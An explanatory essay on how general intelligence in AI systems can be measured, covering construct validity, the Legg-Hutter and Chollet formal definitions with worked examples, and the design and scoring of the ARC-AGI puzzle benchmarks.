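# How to measure general intelligence in AI systems: dedicated tests, combined benchmarks and real-world use

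## What a measure of general intelligence has to do

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, general intelligence is competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. People have it to a considerable degree, and an AI system that matched them would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, DeepSeek and other companies name AGI as their goal, but researchers do not agree on what the term covers or how to establish that a system has achieved it.

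Researchers can try to measure general intelligence in three ways. They can give the system a dedicated intelligence test, designed from a definition of intelligence rather than around a school subject or a job. They can combine its scores on many existing tests, made by other people for other purposes, into a single number called an aggregate index. Or they can examine deployment data, the records of what AI systems do, or what effects they have, when people use them for their own purposes. In all three cases, researchers use behaviour to infer a quality that nobody can observe directly.

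### Why skill at one task proves little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that chess requires general abilities only in people. Allen Newell, a pioneer of computer science, wrote in 1973 that the game involves planning, evaluation, search and several kinds of learning, which seemed to imply that a winning program would need all of these. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, mainly by searching through moves and replies. Neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge that went into it carried over to anything except similar board games.

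A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. A program can play well without having learned to. A pocket calculator instantly multiplies six-digit numbers, which almost no one can do, but this is no evidence that it could plan a journey. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists arithmetic, memory capacity, chess and theorem proving among the indicators of intelligence that fell out of use once machines surpassed people at them.

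Chollet argues that observers who see moving goalposts in that history, with critics withdrawing the word "intelligent" whenever a machine succeeds, confuse a process with its product. In his view, the intelligence behind a chess program is that of the engineers who wrote it, who could have applied it to other problems, as the program could not. Developers can give a system skill without any general ability by building in knowledge of the task, or by supplying so much training data that nearly every new situation resembles an old one. His limiting case is a lookup table that matches each input to the nearest stored example and returns the stored response. With enough stored examples, the table could play any given video game well but would still be useless at a different one.

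### The case for each approach

The argument for a dedicated test is that if developers can give a system skill by supplying knowledge or training data, a test of intelligence has to control for both. The test's designers state what knowledge a test-taker may bring, choose tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and score how well the system handles them. Psychologists similarly assume that people have not practised for an intelligence test. These controls make the test narrower, because tasks that require almost no knowledge leave out much of what people use their intelligence for. Anyone who rejects the test's definition of intelligence also has little reason to accept the score.

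An aggregate index covers more abilities than a single test, with little extra work. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) identify three problems with single tests: each gives a narrow picture, most become too easy within years or even months, and two models can be compared only if someone has run both on the same test. To address these problems, they took 1,324 existing scores for 179 models on 38 tests, which cover fewer than one in five of the possible pairings, and estimated each model's ability and each test's difficulty. The computation takes seconds. The method assumes that one number captures what a model can do, which they concede is false but adopt for simplicity. Chollet's objection also still applies, since developers can know all 38 tests in advance and prepare for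 each.

Deployment data have the advantage of recording outcomes that people care about. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes judging an AI system by its utility, defined as how much using it changes a person's ability to reach a goal. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company is considering a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant solves 89% of a set of programming problems and that engineers close their tickets 32% faster. The company cannot tell from these figures whether junior engineers still learn the trade, whether the code is secure, or how anyone performs once the assistant is gone. The paper also collects more than two dozen real cases from education, health care, software and law in which good scores did not come with good outcomes, though these cases do not establish how often that happens.

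By the same definition, a calculator has high utility for a bookkeeper, even though it only does arithmetic. Records of use bear on general intelligence only when they span many kinds of work. They also arrive late and incomplete. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that feedback buttons and incident logs lag behind events and are prone to survivorship bias, which arises, for instance, when people stop using a tool that failed them and so drop out of the record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that if a company did not log the right things at the start, it may be unable to answer its question with any later analysis.

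### Terms

Researchers compare AI systems on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school math word problems, and an answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored answer.

The *harness* is the software around the model during a test: its prompt, tools, memory and limits. A set of history questions may test the model's memory, but if the harness includes web search, the same questions test its ability to search. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind proposal *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, compare crediting the model with the tool's help to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still favour testing the whole system, because that is what people will use, and ask that the humans in any comparison get the same tools.

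That comparison needs a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. If 200 adults sit the word problems and their median score is 90%, a model that scores 85% falls below the median adult. The result depends heavily on which people take the test, and the same model would look much worse against a sample of mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

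*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, for example when someone posts word problems from a test and their answers on a forum and a developer's web crawler collects the page. *Gaming* is raising a score without improving the ability being tested. For example, a programmer might study one type of IQ puzzle, find a method for solving it and write that method into the code. Examiners guard against both with a *held-out set* of items that they keep secret from developers. They might publish 100 word problems for practice and store another 400 on a private server.

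A benchmark with secret questions can still reach *saturation*, where the best systems all score too high for it to show which is better. If the top five models all solve between 97% and 99% of the word problems, and most of the remaining misses are due to errors in the answer key, the models' order is meaningless.

### Four questions to put to a score

A GSM8K score shows only how well a system did on GSM8K. Treating it as evidence of mathematical reasoning, let alone intelligence, requires an inference, and Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state the theory behind that inference. They contrast general-purpose AI with a program that detects a rare disease. That program has a clear purpose, so evaluators know to measure whether it catches the disease when it is present and avoids false alarms. Plain accuracy would be misleading because, if one patient in a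 thousand is ill, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 99.9% of the time.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality that people say it measures. In the social sciences, a construct is a quality that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of AI models as constructs. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about 53% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The literature distinguishes many kinds of validity, but four questions cover most of the problems that a measure of general intelligence can have.

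A measure of general intelligence has to cover the whole quality. The AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues observe that a benchmark made from such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers. Benchmarks leave wider gaps when the aim is to measure intelligence as a whole. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties and find useful benchmarks for some parts, such as problem solving and perception, but little for attention, learning, social cognition or metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, had already objected to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general progress.

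One test of a measure is whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that a psychologist with a new test for depression can check it against the widely used Beck Depression Inventory. AI research has no equivalent. Desai, Truong and colleagues note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through such validation themselves. So when two reasoning benchmarks disagree, one or both may be faulty, or they may reflect different and equally defensible ideas of reasoning.

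A measure of general intelligence should give different results from measures of other things. If an intelligence test always ranks systems in the same order as a vocabulary test, it may well be measuring vocabulary. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Benchmarks for one capability, such as reasoning, often agreed with benchmarks for another, such as knowledge, as strongly as they agreed among themselves. Benchmarks that shared a format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks that shared a subject. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, were closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks.

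Results like these count against a benchmark of one particular skill, but they are ambiguous for a measure of general intelligence, because a single ability behind all the scores (what psychologists call a general factor) would produce much the same pattern. A more informative check is whether the score differs from things that are clearly not intelligence, such as familiarity with multiple-choice questions or skill at producing a required answer format. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues require specific formats, which can themselves be hard for models.

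A measure of general intelligence should predict something outside itself. Designers of human intelligence tests support them by showing that the scores predict things people value, such as success at school. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to expect their ten faculties to matter in practical work, but they say this has yet to be shown empirically. The same requirement applies to deployment data. A firm's savings from automated invoicing are a real outcome, but they may not help predict how the same system would handle a contract dispute.

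### Comparing, tracking and declaring a threshold

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) follows the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a score rather than of the test itself. The answers to the four questions can therefore depend on how the score is used. People mainly use measures of AI to compare models, track progress over time, and decide whether a system has crossed a threshold such as human level.

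Comparison is the least demanding use of a measure, since only the order has to be right. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks, the models kept their ranking but not their accuracy scores, according to *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI with exams made for people. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly concludes that ImageNet's rankings are good enough for following engineering progress in computer vision, but that its scores are a poor guide to the error rate a user should expect on other images. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, David Rein of the evaluation group METR says the benchmarks that AI companies report help in comparing models, but he doubts that they reveal much about real-world capability.

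To track progress, a measure must also leave room for scores to rise, and a one-point gain must mean the same thing from year to year. A benchmark that ranks current models accurately can be saturated within a year. Scores can also rise steadily because harnesses improve or test items leak into training data, even when the ability being measured hasn't changed. An aggregate index handles saturation well because harder benchmarks can be added as older ones become saturated.

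The same index is little help in setting a threshold. Ho and colleagues have to set the zero of their scale by convention, and they use the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. A model's position shows how it compares with other models and benchmarks, but no point on the scale marks the start of general intelligence. The "coffee test", in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee, sets a clear threshold, but only for one household task. It also gives no number for comparing two systems or measuring a small improvement, a complaint McPherson (2021) makes about all such pass-or-fail tests in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*.

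Human level is hard to use as a threshold, even with a good baseline. *Position* cautions that how a model compares with people on one task may not hold on another, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is neither a neutral target nor a single threshold. Averaging scores can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of people on nine of the ten faculties in the Google DeepMind scheme, but only 10% of people on the tenth, learning. Its average percentile is 86.5, enough to put it ahead of most rivals in a ranking. By Burnell and colleagues' standard, it still does not match the generality of human intelligence, and it is likely to struggle in any job that has to be learned.

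## Two formal definitions: success across all environments, and efficiency in learning

People have long asked whether an adult, who can do more, is more intelligent than a young child, who may adapt to new situations more readily. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call this a fundamental point on which views of intelligence diverge. A system that is strong at nine faculties but weak at learning raises the same question, and two mathematical definitions treat it differently. Legg and Hutter's definition adds up the rewards a system earns across every environment a computer could simulate. Chollet's measures how much new skill a system gains from the information available to it.

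### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition that they distilled from dozens of existing ones: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a numerical reward. In their simplest example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar when it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. With a little imagination, chess or writing a novel can be described in the same way.

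The definition is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π (pi) is the agent, formally a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ (mu) is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a program could simulate, including those that involve chance. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

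K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical random string of the same length has a very high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 20 bits.

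Some such weighting is unavoidable, since there are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already rely on it. A candidate asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should write 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

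Deep Blue scores very low on this scale. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations, repeats the best of them 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That program would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, so its universal intelligence is higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weights each by 2^(−K(μ)) and its fit with events so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can compute K for every string.

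### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the language it is in. To pin down K, Legg and Hutter have to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program and whose code serves as the language. For measuring complexity alone, the choice matters little. With a suitable translator, one machine can run another's programs, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But a few bits more or less in K multiply or divide the weights, which can be enough to reverse a ranking. Imagine that only three environments existed:

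| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | K, machine 1 | Weight, machine 1 | K, machine 2 | Weight, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 1/8 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Third | 0 | 0.9 | 5 | 1/32 | 5 | 1/32 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0 = 0.25, and agent B scores 0.5/4 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/32, or about 0.27, so B, the more versatile agent, scores slightly higher. On machine 2, the description of the first environment is one bit shorter and that of the second is one bit longer. A now scores about 0.46 and B about 0.33, although both behave as before.

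Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that such reversals can be almost total. They describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. They then give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first move. With similar constructions, they show that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine, and that AIXI scores close to zero on others. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

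Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. Their answer was to use a simple machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would hardly affect highly capable agents, and they thought natural choices of machine would not much change the ranking of basic agents, such as the crude learner and Deep Blue.

That answer requires a criterion for which machines count as simple or natural. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to base one on how easily machines simulate each other. He hoped that the probabilities would settle into a stable pattern, but no such pattern exists. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone has to choose the standard. But the proofs establish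 only that rigged machines exist, and it is an empirical question how much the choice matters among machines that people would actually pick.

### Versions that a computer can run

Because K is uncomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a computable measure that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, from the 1990s, had already done this for letter puzzles. On its scale, continuing a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has complexity 9, and continuing c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (the answer is d) has complexity 14. Calculating such a measure can still take a lot of computation. Finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test took more than two trillion program runs, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011).

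The C-test is also passive, since a test-taker's answers don't affect what comes next. In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive successor, the *anytime test*, which draws a sample of environments instead of attempting the infinite sum. They wanted it to work for people, animals, machines and even extraterrestrials. Ordinary IQ tests were unsuitable. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) recounts that in 2003 Dowe and a colleague had written simple programs that scored about as well on IQ tests as people do. The word "anytime" refers to the length of the test. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) explains that the test should estimate the subject's level quickly and improve the estimate the longer it runs.

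Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others later gave a related but much simpler test to people and AI agents. Its environments had only three, six or nine states, and the researchers estimated the complexity of each by compressing its description with gzip, a file-compression program. People did no better than tabular Q-learning, a basic algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. Most people would sooner doubt the test than conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, though someone who believes in a universal scale might accept the result. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

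Legg and Veness avoid computing complexity by sampling environments at random. For their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), they generate random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions, and use each program as an environment that reads the agent's actions and outputs a reward and an observation. Each extra bit halves a program's probability of being generated, so the sampling already gives shorter programs more weight, and the AIQ is just the agent's average reward over the sample. Some programs never stop, and no procedure can always identify these in advance, so Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond.

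Legg and Veness tested agents of increasing sophistication, most of them on 10,000 samples, with up to 100,000 rounds of interaction each. In the longest runs, the agents ranked as theory would suggest. The random agent scored zero. An agent that tracks the average payoff of each action but ignores its observations scored higher, followed by three variants of Q-learning and then MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not lead in shorter runs. The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation. This is some evidence that reasonable reference machines give similar results, though all the variants tested were closely related to one machine.

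Neither test is widely used for language models, probably in part because of cost. Ten thousand samples of 100,000 rounds require a billion decisions, which is manageable for a simple learning algorithm but not for a large language model. The environments are also made of arbitrary symbols, and Legg and Veness found many of the environments generated by 30-symbol programs incomprehensible. A model's knowledge of English, law or biology would not help there, but people who evaluate language models mostly want to know about work where such knowledge is useful.

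### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale for all intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had answered this objection in advance by pointing out that the theorem gives all problems equal weight, while their definition does not. Chollet also argues that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a trivial rule of always going to the farthest point. He therefore ties intelligence to a scope of tasks and recommends that AI researchers use tasks relevant to people.

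Within that scope, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising from them. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet's formal model separates the *intelligent system* from the *skill program* it produces. If a training algorithm turns games of Go into a network that plays Go, the algorithm is part of the intelligent system and the network is a skill program.

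The separation matters because developers can raise a system's skill by training it on more data. The lookup table from the previous section is the extreme case. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Training on more games might have fixed those weaknesses, but on Chollet's account it would have raised the system's skill at Dota 2 without making it more efficient at learning.

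For tasks that a system either solves or fails to solve, his formula is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

θ (theta) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω (omega) is the value that the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of training situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches θ, so a system that learns the task only some of the time loses credit.

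Each of the remaining three terms is a fraction of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Chollet measures this information with Kolmogorov complexity.

- P, the priors, is the share that the system already has when training begins.
- E, the experience, is the relevant information that training supplies and that the system has not yet absorbed. Irrelevant data count for nothing, but a slow learner pays again each time it needs to see the same lesson.
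- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share still missing when one has both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. (Chollet's text calls GD the share that these two explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 100 bits long. One system starts with 20 of those bits and gets 30 from training, and the other 50 are in neither the initial system nor the training solution. If it solves the task, its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A second system starts with 60 bits and gets 30 from training, which leaves only 10, so its ratio is 0.1 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. Both solve the task, but the second system's built-in knowledge lowers its ratio in two ways, by increasing the information used and by reducing the difficulty of what remained.

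The formula penalizes a system only for the information it uses. Chollet mentions computing time, energy and risk as possible additions but leaves them out, so a system that tries a billion candidate solutions can score as well as one that finds the answer at once. Legg and Hutter object to including that kind of efficiency in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. The objection doesn't apply to efficiency in the use of data. They accept that their own measure partly captures this, since an agent that learns quickly starts earning rewards sooner. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a middle position, treating efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but holding that the everyday notion probably covers more.

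### Priors and experience in a model trained on the web

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score for a real system either. The shortest solution to a task is generally unknown, and Chollet calls it "generally impractical" to fully quantify prior knowledge.

The difficulty is worse for a language model trained on much of the web. Its training could count as priors or as experience, depending on whether the evaluation starts from the finished model or the untrained network. Both terms are in the same denominator, so the label matters less than the amount, which evaluators don't know. The volume of text is a poor guide to that amount, because only information relevant to the task counts. Trillions of words might contain nothing useful for a particular puzzle, or they might contain the puzzle and its solution. To find out, an evaluator would need access to the training data and a way to search it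 for anything from which a model could piece together an answer, including copies of the puzzle.

To get around this, Chollet proposes comparing only systems with similar priors. The tasks should be unfamiliar, come with few examples, and assume only knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as the idea that objects persist. He built the ARC-AGI puzzles on these principles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says his definition is hard to satisfy by accumulating training data, but warns that a benchmark built on it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

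### Where the two definitions disagree

We can use the three environments from the toy example again, with the weights from machine 1, to compare two systems. For the first, a developer works out good responses for all three environments in advance and stores them in a huge lookup table. The table earns 0.9 in each environment from the first move. The second system, the learner, starts with almost no relevant knowledge and loses some reward while exploring, so it earns only 0.7 in each. By the end of its training, it is as skilled as the table.

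The three weights add up to 13/32, which makes universal intelligence about 0.37 for the table and 0.28 for the learner, so the table ranks first. The table contains the whole solution before training begins, so on Chollet's definition its priors are 1 and its experience and generalisation difficulty are both 0, which gives a score of 0. If the learner's priors are 0.1, its experience 0.4 and its generalisation difficulty 0.5, its score is 1 and the learner ranks first.

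Legg and Hutter accept this consequence, writing that they do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Their position is easier to defend for the full definition than for a test. A table that did well across all computable environments would be too large to build, so any real system with a very high score would have to learn. But a practical test uses a finite number of environments, and developers who know which ones can build a table that covers them.

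## The ARC-AGI puzzles: testing how efficiently a system learns something new

A test of learning needs tasks that developers have never seen, so that they can't prepare answers. Chollet published his first attempt at such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), in 2019, together with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and runs a yearly competition with cash prizes.

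### Finding a rule from three examples

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is a puzzle made of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, usually three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid (the input) into the second (the output). In a simple puzzle, the first input might show a blue ring, and its output the same ring filled in with yellow. The second input might show two rings and an open curve, with only the rings filled in the output. The test-taker then gets a new input and has two attempts to draw the right output, cell by cell. People see colours on a screen, while language models usually get rows of digits, each digit standing for one of ten colours.

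Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain how the design prevents test-takers from preparing. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next, and three examples are far too few for the statistical learning that neural networks normally rely on. The tasks require no language or facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, inside versus outside, and simple counting, which children typically have before the age of four. The public training tasks demonstrate all of these ideas, so test-takers start with roughly the same prior knowledge. Official scores come only from held-out tasks. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 fully private tasks for the competition and 120 "semi-private" ones, which could leak because the foundation sends them to AI companies' servers when it tests their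 models.

The foundation also wants tasks that ordinary people can solve. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 untrained participants and kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. People need about 30 seconds for an average task in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes for one in ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

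AI systems made slow progress at first. In 2020, 913 teams entered the first competition, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Similar programs dominated for the next three years. Language models grew much larger over the same period, but this barely helped, and even the base models of March 2026 do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answer without reasoning first. Scores jumped in 2024. One competition entry reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in the puzzle it has to solve. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, also made rapid progress.

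Both versions are now close to saturation. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Systems made little headway on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, but reached 90% on ARC-AGI-2 sixteen months after its release.

*ARC-AGI-3* says the first two versions of the test had predictive power. It describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of its time to pinpoint the arrival of reasoning models, which later made coding agents commercially useful. The claim has some force, because scores stayed low as models grew and rose when models began to work differently. But the test's designers made the claim after the fact, and it concerns a single transition. A correlation between many models' scores and their later performance elsewhere would be stronger evidence.

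### How look-alike tasks defeat a secret test

A held-out set stops developers from training on the test's exact questions, but they can still train on very similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, and repeats the process. This can produce millions of puzzles.

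Suppose a secret puzzle, which nobody at the company has seen, requires filling in closed shapes and then reflecting the grid. If the model has practised on thousands of generated puzzles about filling, thousands about reflecting and many that combine the two, it has little left to learn. In Chollet's formula, the training has reduced the generalisation difficulty and added to what the system already knows. An evaluator who cannot see the training will conclude that the model learned on the spot what it had learned earlier from a vast amount of practice.

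Some competitors do this openly. NVIDIA's NVARC team combined test-time training with heavy use of synthetic puzzles to win the 2025 competition, scoring 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The evidence for commercial models is indirect. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it sent the puzzles as bare arrays of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta, matching ARC-AGI's colour code.

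This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising because the format is public and popular. It doesn't show that Google generated look-alike puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe that models have overfitted to both versions, but say they cannot tell whether developers intended this or how much it raised scores. They concluded that the next version's secret tasks should differ in kind from the public ones.

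### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes mean or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ls20, one of the public games, in which the player carries a symbol and has to transform it until it matches a target before running out of energy. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine ideas from earlier levels.

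The designers again assumed only core knowledge, so the games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go". They judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

Only 25 of the 135 games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are fully private, for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games, or on imitations of them, should help less than it did with the earlier versions. Developers could still train their models on a much wider range of invented games. The foundation tests commercial models through the companies' servers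 and cannot see how they were trained.

To establish a human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants got no instructions and could attempt each game only once. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level, and for many games six or more did. Participants tried about nine games on average in a 90-minute session and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved.

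### Scoring by the number of moves

The foundation scores a system by how many moves it needs compared with people, on the assumption that a player who understands a game quickly will waste fewer moves. It calls the measure Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). For each level, h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system takes, and the level score is:

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

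A system that matches the baseline scores 100% on the level. Because the ratio is squared, a system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs four times as many scores about 6%. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for each game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The final result is the unweighted average over all games.

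Take a game with five levels and a human baseline of 10 actions on each. An agent finishes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 2.5 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores 2.5/15, or 16.7%. Without the squaring, it would score 30%. If the score depended only on which levels the agent finished, with the same weights, it would be 66.7%.

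An agent's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it finishes, however efficiently it plays them. Mainly to save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the lowest possible score for a finished level is 4%.

The sources differ on when the limit of 1.15 applies. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before squaring, as above, so a level score can reach 132%. But the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, which implies a cap after squaring, and Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, writes the formula that way. The difference matters only for agents that beat the baseline on some levels and miss it on others. Suppose an agent completes the first four levels of the same game in 8 actions each. To score 100% for the game, it can then take up to 16 actions on the fifth level if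 the cap applies before squaring, but no more than 11 if it applies afterwards.

At launch, the foundation used the second-best of the ten players as the human baseline and gave no credit for beating that player, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March. In April 2026 it switched to the median of the players who finished each level, using the upper of the two middle players when an even number finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky run could set the old baseline, and that one poor level could spoil an otherwise excellent result.

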